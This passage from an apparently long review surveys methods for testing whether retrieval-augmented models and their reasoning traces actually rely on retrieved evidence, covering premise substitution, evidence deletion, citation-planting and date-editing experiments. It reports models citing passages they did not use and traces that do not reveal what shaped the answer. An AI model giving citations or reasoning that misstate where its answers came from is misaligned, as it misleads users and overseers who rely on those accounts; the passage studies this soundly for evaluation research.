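An ordinary RAG system may not produce a figure near 82.8%, because many of these questions are about details of one particular document, which a model is unlikely to remember from training. *DocTrace* also acknowledges that the test does not show that the model follows the graph it writes. Testing that would require changing the graph itself.

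### Changing a single premise

Measuring how often an intervention test is wrong requires cases where the true dependencies are known. Nakamura used ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories. A puzzle might state that Alex is a wumpus, that every wumpus is a tumpus and that every tumpus is a rompus, and then ask whether Alex is a rompus. The benchmark lists the premises each step requires. The premises are part of the puzzle, so there is no retriever.

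To test which steps depend on the premise "Every wumpus is a tumpus", Nakamura replaced "tumpus" with a new word, such as "zqtumpus", throughout the puzzle and reran the model. The step "Alex is a tumpus" should become "Alex is a zqtumpus", while steps that don't depend on the premise should keep the same conclusion. As a control, Nakamura also reworded the premise without changing its meaning, for example from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y". A step counts as depending on a premise only if its conclusion changes with the new word and stays the same with the rewording.

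On 50 puzzles with GPT-4o, the test found 82% of the true dependencies, and 79% of the dependencies it reported were real, for an F1 of 0.806. A baseline that only checked whether repeated answers agreed had an F1 of 0.343, but it was a weak baseline because agreement between answers doesn't show which premises mattered. An entailment classifier would have been a more useful comparison.

All 33 dependencies the test missed involved premises that introduce an individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus". Replacing "wumpus" everywhere turns the premises into "Alex is a zqwumpus" and "Every zqwumpus is a tumpus". The conclusion is still "Alex is a tumpus", so the step appears not to depend on a premise it needs.

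This blind spot affects the paper's most striking figure, Nakamura's report that 66% of the correctly solved puzzles had at least one step that did not respond to a premise it required. Nakamura labels this "right answer, wrong reasoning" but acknowledges that all of these cases involved a premise that introduces an individual, so the figure is poor evidence that GPT-4o reasoned badly. An earlier version gave 28%. The figure rose after corrections to how the program substituted words and matched the model's steps to the official ones, which shows how much these tests can depend on small details.

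Replacing the word in only one premise avoids the blind spot, but it breaks the chain of reasoning and can change every later step. Combining both kinds of replacement, with a filter for these later changes, raised the F1 slightly to 0.819.

ProntoQA's sentences are regular enough that a program can usually convert each step into a standard form, but it could not process about 12% of the step–premise pairs in the main test. Counting these and other unmatched cases as negatives lowers the F1 to 0.703. Ordinary reasoning traces would be considerably harder to compare.

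### Removing the evidence in several rounds

Deng and colleagues gave models real claims, each with a set of numbered sentences, and asked whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it or did not provide enough information. The models also had to cite the sentences behind their verdicts. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds.

A model that relies on the evidence should switch its verdict to "not enough information" when that evidence is removed, but many did not. For example, when judging the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, Llama 3.1 8B first cited sentence 1. After the researchers removed that sentence, the model kept its verdict and cited sentence 7, which did not justify the verdict.

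The three scores compare accuracy before and after deletion. Let *a*₀ be the share of verdicts that are correct before deletion, and *a*ᵣ the share that still match the original correct label after *r* rounds.

- Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀
- End-State Retention = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀
- Ideal Offset = 1 − the average of *a*₁ to *a*₄

Higher is better for all three measures, despite the names of the last two. The table gives results on FEVER as percentages. The accuracies after deletion are calculated from the published scores. Two rows show versions of Llama that the researchers fine-tuned on FEVER.

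| Model | Correct at start | After one round | After four rounds | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
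| Llama, trained with REAL | 95.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

The scores after one round may not measure memory, because a model may cite only one of three sentences that each support its verdict, leaving the other two in the evidence. Repeating the deletion reduces this problem, so the 26.7% that Llama still got right after four rounds is better evidence of reliance on memory than the 46.7% after one. A fall in accuracy could also come from models switching between "supported" and "refuted" at random, but the rate of such switches was no more than 3% for any model and dataset.

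Standard fine-tuning produced the most accurate model in the table and the one least affected by losing its evidence. This may be partly because its training examples always included the evidence, so it was never trained to answer "not enough information". But a model that had merely stopped using that label would have to guess between the other two, and this one was right 86% of the time, so it must have used memory or the remaining sentences.

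REAL, the researchers' training method, shows the model each claim twice. With the full set of sentences, the model learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. With the evidence removed, it learns to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. Because FEVER's annotators did not mark every supporting sentence, the researchers used three other language models to find more and added those that at least two of the models identified.

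The effect carried over to datasets not used in training. Immediate Sensitivity was 92.2% on SciFact, 95.6% on Climate-FEVER and 92.6% on Check-COVID. Deng and colleagues say that this did not reduce accuracy. That is true compared with the original Llama model, but accuracy on Climate-FEVER was 74.9%, 9.6 points lower than with standard fine-tuning.

REAL's near-perfect scores are also less surprising because the test closely resembles the training. The model learned to answer "not enough information" when sentences were missing, and the researchers did not delete uncited sentences as a control, so it might have learned to recognise gaps in the text. Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several sources, so such a model could answer "not enough information" too often there, which would fit the drop in accuracy.

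### Combining intervention with entailment

An entailment classifier can find that the retrieved evidence supports a reasoning trace even if the model didn't use that evidence. Changing the evidence and watching the result can show whether the model used it, including when it doesn't support the trace. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) combines the two tests.

Their method first converts the facts in the context and each reasoning step into simple logical statements. It then estimates which facts the model relied on when writing each step, using counterfactual comparisons of what the model would have done otherwise. Finally, it checks the step with a language-model judge and an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Each step gets three scores:

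- **Groundedness** measures whether the full context supports the step.
- **Validity** measures whether the facts the model relied on support the step.
- **Utility** measures whether the step helps reach the final answer.

The method is useful here because groundedness and validity differ. For example, passage 1 gives the reason stated in the step "The Harlow bridge closed because its cables had corroded", while passage 3 only reports corrosion two years earlier.

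| What the model relied on | Grounded? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Passage 3 only | Yes | No |
| Memory only | Yes | No |

An entailment check alone would pass all three cases. A removal test alone would find an effect in the first two, even though passage 3 does not justify the step. A remark about the ferry could be grounded and valid but still lack utility, because it has nothing to do with why the bridge closed.

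Pramanik and colleagues combine the three scores into one faithfulness score and report that their method outperformed several alternatives, including perturbation tests, on OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA. A single score is convenient for ranking models, but it could hide the difference between groundedness and validity. The validity score also depends on the estimate of what the model relied on, so a well-supported step can look invalid if that estimate misses a passage.

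### When two passages contain the same fact

Such estimates are most likely to miss a passage when another contains the same information. Suppose the retriever returns only passages 1 and 2, which both attribute the closure to corroded cables. One model takes its answer from the passages, and another can produce the same answer without them.

| Passages supplied | Model that uses the passages | Model that answers from memory |
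|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Corroded cables | Corroded cables |
| 2 only | Corroded cables | Corroded cables |
| 1 only | Corroded cables | Corroded cables |
| Neither | Doesn't know | Corroded cables |

Removing either passage alone has no effect on either model, so testing one passage at a time would make it look as if neither model used them. The models respond differently only when both passages are removed.

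Jain and Vedam found this pattern in real questions. They took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages, and removed the passages separately and then together. The single removals lowered average answer F1 by 0.205 and 0.186, while removing both lowered it by 0.493. In 13.7% of the questions, neither single removal harmed the answer, but removing both made it fail. Jain and Vedam describe these passages as complementary, but "redundant" seems a better word if either one is enough by itself.

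*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) located every copy of 157 facts in MMLongBench-Doc, the benchmark used in the DocTrace masking test. For 41–56% of these facts, the answer stayed correct when only the officially marked location was masked but was wrong when every copy was masked. Some of the 55 answers that survived masking in *DocTrace* may therefore have depended on copies of the evidence elsewhere in the document.

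*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that redundancy can also inflate the total credit, because repeated text gives a test more pieces to remove without adding information. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that deletion does only somewhat better than chance at finding where a claim came from, with AUROCs of 0.541 to 0.667.

Testing every combination of passages would solve the problem for small sets, but five passages can be removed in 31 combinations, and twenty in more than a million. With entailment labels, a researcher can instead remove all the passages that entail the answer at once, then remove the same number of neutral passages as a control. REAL's search for additional supporting sentences serves a similar purpose. Removing passages by label still depends on the labels being right, since one missed passage could be enough to preserve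 the answer. It also can't detect use when the model would have remembered the answer without the passages.

### Changed tasks, random variation and cost

Another objection is that removing text changes the task as well as the evidence. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* gives an extreme example: removing the question disrupts the output regardless of the evidence, so a test could attribute most of the output to the question. Removing a passage is less drastic, but it shortens the prompt and shifts the model's attention to other text. For this reason, Jain and Vedam describe their results as sensitivity to changes in the prompt, not as causal contribution in the strongest sense.

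Removing a passage also shortens the prompt, and replacing it with another passage partly controls for that. In CUE-R, replacement and removal lowered the share of correct answers by almost the same amount, so the shorter prompt probably explains little of the drop. The choice of replacement didn't seem to matter. In a separate test on about 99 questions, Qwen3 8B answered 35.4% correctly whether the new passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the original passage.

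CUE-R told the models to use only the passages, so a model that answers "Unknown" after a passage is removed may simply be following instructions. With a looser prompt, it might have answered from memory, so the result may not apply to a system that uses a different prompt.

Random variation between runs is a problem even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to minimise it. It caused 36 of the 39 false positives in Nakamura's main test. False positives matter most when few of the retrieved passages affect the answer. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for each of 100 questions and uses one per question. At the rates in *DocTrace*, removing each passage in turn would change the answer for about 83 of the 100 used passages and 86 of the 900 unused ones, so more than half of the apparent effects would be false.

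Repeating the runs helps, and Nakamura suggests taking a majority vote over three. If the false changes occurred independently each time, voting would cut them from 86 to about 23 and raise the number of used passages detected to about 92. But some placebo effects may recur on every run, and voting would not remove those.

Each repetition requires more computation. CUE-R needs four runs to test one passage, and the test by Deng and colleagues needs five runs per claim. The puzzle audit needs the original run plus three altered runs per premise, which comes to 13 to 22 runs for a puzzle with four to seven premises. Deng and colleagues recommend their test for diagnosing models, not for routine large-scale evaluation.

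This may be acceptable for a developer, because testing a few hundred questions can show how often a system's answers depend on its passages, without rerunning every answer. But the clinician needs to know about the one answer in front of her, and the developer's sample gives her only an average.

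## Whether support shows where a claim came from

The clinician can't easily rerun the system to learn where a particular answer came from. An entailment check would help her more if it also showed origin, because she could then presume that any claim the guideline entails came from the guideline.

When the guideline supports a claim, there is some reason to presume the claim came from it, because the model had the guideline in its prompt and a detailed claim rarely matches a document by accident. But the model may have learned the same fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) uses two terms from earlier work for this distinction. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports a statement, and contributive attribution finds a source that helped produce it. An entailment classifier does only corroborative attribution,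 and the disagreement is over how much that tells us about whether the source helped produce the claim.

How well support shows that a claim came from the retrieved passages depends on what the model could have written without them. Suppose a system writes 100 claims, 90 from the passages and 10 from memory. A perfect classifier finds that the passages support all 90, and also 8 of the 10 from memory, because the model remembered those facts correctly. Of the 98 supported claims, 92% came from the passages, compared with 90% of all the claims, so support is very weak evidence here of where a claim came from. If the passages were private records that the model had never seen, perhaps only 1 of the 10 claims from memory would match, and 99% of the supported claims would have come from the passages.

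### Planting words from the answer in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a passage that could not have supplied its answer. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations, and gave it five Wikipedia passages per question. After the model answered, they took a short phrase it had cited a source for, added it to a different passage and asked the question again.

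In one case, the model named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage for the name, along with the two passages it had cited before.

| Passage that received the phrase | Times the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random passage from another question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
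| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 290 of 525 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. That figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited in one condition, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations may have been genuine. The totals also exclude the 30–37% of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

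In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to choose between the planted passage and the original. At first, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

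They also asked how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. For passages the model had received but not cited, the control is the original run, so the rate is zero. They counted every case, including those where the phrase did not reappear, because even with nothing planted, the same four words came back in only 60–74% of answers. The citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which are all based on Wikipedia, but for only 2.9% on a set of web pages.

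These rates are far below 57%, but the model, citation rule and counting method all differ, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, including Search-R1 and ReSearch, that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. Rewarding correct answers had not detectably improved their citations, although the study could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

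The meaning of a moved citation is open to dispute. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. In the Ledger example, a plot summary about Batman and the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" offers at least a hint of support. The test shows that citations can follow matching words, but not that the answer came from memory.

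van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to add a citation. Much of the effect came from components that seemed to match a name in the question with the same name in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most important influences.

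This suggests how a model could cite a document for an answer it remembered. It could recall Uganda's capital from training and cite a document because the document mentions Uganda. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they have not shown that answering and citing are separate processes.

### Replacing a value and asking again

*Cited but Unused* tests where the answer came from instead of where the citation goes. Its method, counterfactual value substitution, has four steps:

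1. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. Label the claim "contextual" if the new answer gives the false value and "parametric" if it repeats the original one.

The researchers exclude values that also appear in the question, because the model could read them there. They also discard the 19–24% of cases in which the answer gives neither value.

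For example, when passages about the Seljuk Empire were edited to give 1866 as the year it began, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, the original date, and cited two of the passages. On another question, the same model followed edited passages and wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with longer answers. The last two columns of the table give the share of each kind of claim that carried a citation.

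| Model | Claims that kept the original value | Parametric claims with a citation | Contextual claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 94% | 98% |

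Larger Qwen models generally kept the original value more often, perhaps because they remember more. But size doesn't explain all of the variation, since Llama kept it almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The models with 3 billion or more parameters cited a source about as often when they ignored the edited value as when they followed it, so a citation was almost no help in telling whether a model had followed the edited value.

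### How the edit affects the result

In an early version of the experiment, the researchers edited the text of the passages but not their titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" gave the year as 2029, a model could still get 2016 from the title, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it had recalled the year from memory. They found the problem when people checked a sample of the labels and disagreed with 18 of them, 15 for this reason.

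Editing the titles and excluding values that appeared in the question reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. The researchers say the error had roughly doubled their rates. The effect varied widely, and on QAMPARI the rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%.

The choice of false value matters too. For the main results, the researchers moved dates by 18 to 40 years. They also tried smaller and larger changes with two models.

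| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The origin of the first answer can't depend on which false date someone chooses afterwards, so the test must also be measuring something else, which the researchers describe as resistance to contradicting evidence. A model could take 1037 from the passage the first time and then reject 1866 as absurd. It could also recall 1037 from memory and then follow the edited passage the second time. The label is good evidence of which source the second answer followed, but weaker evidence of where the first answer came from.

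Small changes are probably the fairest test because they make the model less likely to reject the passage. The prompt also has to stay the same when comparing models, because going from zero to four worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%.

Qwen2.5-14B's answers often questioned the edited fact. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be wrong. In 140 cases, the answer included the false value, the true value and an objection to the source. The main results count these cases as contextual because the answer asserts the false value. Excluding them would raise the model's parametric rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

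### Why entailment scores missed the difference

With these labels, the researchers tested whether entailment scores show where a claim came from. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random parametric claim as more suspicious than a random contextual one. An entailment classifier ranks claims with lower support scores as more suspicious.

Suppose two parametric claims have support scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and three contextual claims have scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Pairing each parametric claim with each contextual claim gives six pairs. The parametric claim has the lower score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

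The DeBERTa classifier in *Cited but Unused* averaged 0.514 across the six models when it used the highest entailment score from any retrieved passage. Checking only the cited passage gave 0.532 on Qwen2.5-7B, and three other entailment classifiers did little better.

The researchers call this failure structural, because a model that answers from memory, like the second Berlin model, picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary retrieval, but it doesn't explain this experiment's result, because the editing had removed that agreement.

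For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 parametric claims and for 96.5% of the cited contextual claims. If a claim dates the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 and the cited passage gives 1866, the correct label is "contradicting". An accurate classifier should therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Instead, the parametric claims had a higher average entailment score (0.329) than the contextual ones (0.214).

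The classifier evidently missed many changed dates, a known weakness of such models. The score of 0.214 suggests it also missed much genuine support. The higher average for parametric claims is weak evidence that they had more support. There were only 35 of them, and the AUROC of 0.532 means they tended to rank very slightly lower on support, if the researchers scored this check in the same direction as the others. A few high scores could have pulled up the average.

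A better classifier could fix this problem without fixing the structural one. The table shows what a perfect classifier would find.

| Where the claim came from | Edited passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| The passages | Entailed | Entailed |
| Memory, recalled correctly | Contradicted | Entailed |

The tested classifiers failed on edited passages, where the two labels differ, because they made mistakes. With ordinary passages the labels are the same, so no improvement in the classifier could separate the claims. This follows without an experiment, but researchers could measure how often it matters in practice by scoring the original answers against the unedited passages and using the edited run only to label where each claim came from.

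### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

The methods that worked best in *Cited but Unused* compared the model's predictions with and without the passages. At the point where the answer gives a year, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the model would have predicted 1037 without the passages, adding them should change those probabilities less than if it could not predict the year.

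One way to measure the change is by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Each year counts as one option. If the model without passages gives 1037 a probability of 0.9 and one other year 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives eight years equal probability, the entropy is 3 bits. If an unedited passage then raises the probability of 1037 to 0.99 in both cases, leaving 0.01 for one other year, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The passage has reduced the entropy by 0.39 bits when the model already gave 1037 a high probability, and by 2.92 bits when it didn't.

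The researchers compared ten methods on the same claims. Nearly all were the researchers' own versions of published ideas, so the results are more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging particular systems.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in predictions at the disputed value (two methods) | 0.79 |
| Change in the likelihood of the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.67–0.70 |
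| Contribution of particular passages (four methods) | 0.59–0.67 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin, which weighs memory against the passages | 0.46 |

They also ran the published version of ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B. ContextCite removes random combinations of passages, 64 per claim in this test, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each passage contributes. Its AUROC was 0.507. Memory and redundant passages probably weaken it, as they do other removal tests.

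Even 0.79 is not good enough for checking individual answers. At best, 45% of the claims the detector flagged were parametric, so most warnings would be false alarms. The detector was also given the disputed value, which made its task easier. When it had to check every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

The more basic problem is that the detector mainly detects what the model knows. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value for 220 of its claims but not for another 205. Claims were parametric more often when the model knew the value (29 of 220, or 13.2%) than when it did not (6 of 205, or 2.9%), but it still followed the edited passage in the other 191 cases where it knew the value. Among the 220 claims with known values, where it is hardest to tell memory from reading, the AUROC was only 0.651.

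Trinh and colleagues tried to control what a model had learned by fine-tuning it on cybersecurity documents. They then gave it questions with six excerpts each, three drawn from those documents and three based on documents left out of the fine-tuning. ContextCite and three similar methods could not distinguish the two kinds of excerpt, and the best was right 52% of the time. Three of the four methods also tended to give lower scores after fine-tuning. A low score can therefore mean that an excerpt is irrelevant or that the model had already learned the information in it.

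The study is good evidence that these scores are ambiguous, but it doesn't show which source the answers came from, because its labels only record whether the model had trained on an excerpt. A model can still use an excerpt to answer when it already knows what the excerpt says.

Reading the model's internal states looks more promising. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created examples in which the model had only one possible source. They deleted a name from the passage if the model could recall it, and left it in if the model couldn't. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal activations. The best probes had an average F1 of about 0.95 to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

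Part of that success came from the passages' wording, since classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68. In a harder test, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage. A simple probe still scored 0.72, but a more complex one fell to 0.54, close to chance.

*Cited but Unused* did not test methods that read a model's internal states, so its negative results don't rule them out. But when the answer could have come from either memory or the passage, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, and there was no independent label to check this against. The clinician would face the same problem. She also couldn't run the probe on a commercial model whose internals are private, and each model needs its own probe.

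### Editing values before comparing concepts

Comparing passage labels with the concepts in a trace has the same weakness, and more accurate labels would not fix it. The no-retrieval baseline can show that the model could produce "corrosion" and "cables" without the passages, but not whether it took them from the passages when it had them.

An edited value is more informative, because the model is unlikely to know it from training. Suppose researchers change the month of the Harlow bridge closure from March to May in every passage. They leave 2019 alone, because the question contains it. The month in the new trace then has a fairly clear interpretation:

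| Month in the trace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| May | The trace took the month from the passages |
| March | The model remembered the month, or the researchers missed a copy |
| Both | The model noticed a conflict |
| Neither | The test says nothing about where the trace's content came from |

Entailment labels would help researchers find every passage that needs changing, as with removal tests. Researchers would need to keep the original labels for comparison, because the edited passages would no longer entail a March closure.

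Even a clear result for the month is little evidence of where the model got the cause of the closure. To test that, researchers would have to replace every mention of corrosion in the passages, including "rust" in passage 2, and rewrite any sentence that no longer made sense. Dates are much easier to edit, which helps explain why *Cited but Unused* relied mostly on them. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained a value that the researchers could replace. On ELI5, which asks for longer explanations, only 16.5% did, and only four of the claims the researchers could label there were parametric.

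The study also tested only answers, not reasoning traces, and only models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models may remember more, but they may also be better at spotting edits, as Qwen2.5-14B was. A reasoning trace gives a model more room to discuss the edits it spots. If a model writes in its trace that the passages give May but the bridge actually closed in March, "May" came from the passages, yet the model may still answer "March".

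## Whether the trace shows what the answer relied on

A model can write "May" in its trace and still answer "March". Comparing the passages with the trace is therefore informative about the answer only if the answer depends on the trace and the trace mentions whatever influenced the answer.

Researchers disagree about how often these conditions hold. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that traces can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, though they would still use traces for communication and monitoring. However, traces often make answers more accurate, and editing a trace often changes the answer.

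### Crossing traces with changed evidence

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* examines what a model does when its trace supports one answer and the retrieved passages support another. This can happen when the documents change after a system stores a trace but before it answers.

For each question drawn from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a language model proposed a false answer of the same type as the true one, and the researchers replaced the true answer with it throughout the supporting paragraphs. They kept a question only if the same model could recover the true answer from the original paragraphs and the false one from the edited version. This left 683 pairs of original and edited versions from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. Each tested model then wrote a trace from each version, and the researchers kept the pairs in which each trace stated only the answer that its version supported.

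For the Harlow bridge, one version would blame corroded cables and the other flood damage. Combining each version with each trace gives four cases:

| Passages at answer time | Conclusion of the stored trace | Answer if the model follows the passages | Answer if it follows the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | Corrosion | Corrosion | Corrosion |
| Corrosion | Flood damage | Corrosion | Flood damage |
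| Flood damage | Corrosion | Flood damage | Corrosion |
| Flood damage | Flood damage | Flood damage | Flood damage |

The models answered in two ways, neither of which let them reason further. In "continuation", the researchers inserted the stored trace into the model's thinking, after the question and passages, and had the model write its answer immediately. In a "separate call", they sent a new request with thinking turned off, containing the question, the trace and then the passages.

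The table shows how many points of accuracy the trace added when it agreed with the passages, and how often the answer followed the passages when the trace conflicted with them.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy added: continuation | Accuracy added: separate call | Followed passages: continuation | Followed passages: separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
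| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

On HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b benefited equally from its trace whether it answered by continuation or in a separate call. But when the trace was out of date, the model repeated the trace's conclusion in 69.4% of conflicts when it answered by continuation and in 15.9% when it used a separate call.

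Memory explains some of this. With continuation, gpt-oss-20b followed an outdated trace 77.1% of the time when the trace gave the true answer, which the model may already have known. But it also did so 61.7% of the time when the trace gave the false answer. In those cases the answer almost certainly came from the trace, because the current passages contradicted the trace and the model was unlikely to have learned the false answer in training.

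### Why deleting the trace misses the difference

A simpler test is to delete the trace and see whether the answer changes. On the HotpotQA pairs where trace and passages agreed, deleting the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups. It changed 19.7% of answers with continuation and 22.0% with a separate call. Judging by deletion alone, the answers depend on the trace to about the same extent in both set-ups.

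Deleting the trace doesn't show whether the model would follow the trace or the passages if they conflicted, because both support the same answer. Without the trace, the model can usually still get the answer from the passages, whichever source it would have followed. Removing one of two passages that state the same fact has the same problem.

The trace can also hide how much the passages contribute to the answer. In another part of the study, Qwen3-14B wrote traces for 2,000 HotpotQA questions with all the passages available. The researchers then removed the passages, the trace or both before the model answered. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

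| | With the trace | Without the trace |
|---|---|---|
| With the passages | 53.2 | 43.6 |
| Without the passages | 50.6 | 16.1 |

Removing only the passages lowered the score by 2.6 points, because the trace already contained what the model needed from them. Removing both the passages and the trace lowered it by 37.1 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, changed only 6.9% of its answers when it lost all the passages after writing its trace. Anyone testing whether a passage matters should therefore remove it before the model writes its trace, as Jain and Vedam did by rerunning each question from the start.

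### The last line and the order of the prompt

Concept coverage counts every part of the trace equally, but the answer may depend on only a small part. To find out which part, the researchers gave two Qwen3 models different pieces of their own traces, together with all the passages. The results are again percentages of exact matches, from a separate run.

| Part of the trace supplied | Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue |
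|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Final line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Everything except the final line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| None | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |

The final line alone gave nearly as much benefit as the whole trace. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, the rest of the trace gave almost no benefit without it. The larger model kept about two-thirds of the benefit on HotpotQA without the final line, so its earlier lines probably often stated or implied the answer too.

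Two further edits to the trace cast more doubt on concept coverage. Across four sizes of Qwen3, deleting the step that most resembled the supporting evidence turned only 5.4–16.3% of correct answers into wrong ones. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage turned 39.9–63.6% wrong, even though the model still had all the evidence. The step that contributes most to coverage may therefore affect the final answer much less than the conclusion stated in the trace does.

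The order of the prompt also affects whether the answer follows the passages or the trace. The separate call placed the passages last. When they came before the trace instead, the share of HotpotQA conflicts in which the answer followed the passages fell from 74.2% to 37.8% for Gemma4-E4B and from 60.1% to 28.8% for Qwen3-14B. For these two models, much of the apparent reliance on the trace is a tendency to follow whatever comes last. For gpt-oss-20b, the share fell only from 78.0% to 70.8%. Most of its gap came from putting the trace in the thinking section and keeping the original reasoning instruction, two changes that were not tested separately.

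When told to check its trace, Qwen3-14B followed the passages in 12.9% of conflicts, slightly less often than when it simply continued. It followed them in 86.6% of conflicts when it had to reason again from the current passages, with the old trace supplied as possibly outdated notes.

An ordinary RAG system writes its trace and answer from the same passages, so this kind of conflict should be less common there. The study also kept only traces that explicitly stated an answer. Still, ordinary answering resembles continuation, where the answer usually followed the trace, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about the answer by reading the trace.

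Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, provide further evidence that traces affect answers. They asked three models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose questions for which one item almost always appeared. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning, such as a decision to avoid Einstein. This reduced the share of lists containing the expected item from more than 99% to 7–44%, depending on the model and the reason given. The inserted thought was an explicit instruction to omit something, so it probably had a stronger effect than a retrieved fact would.

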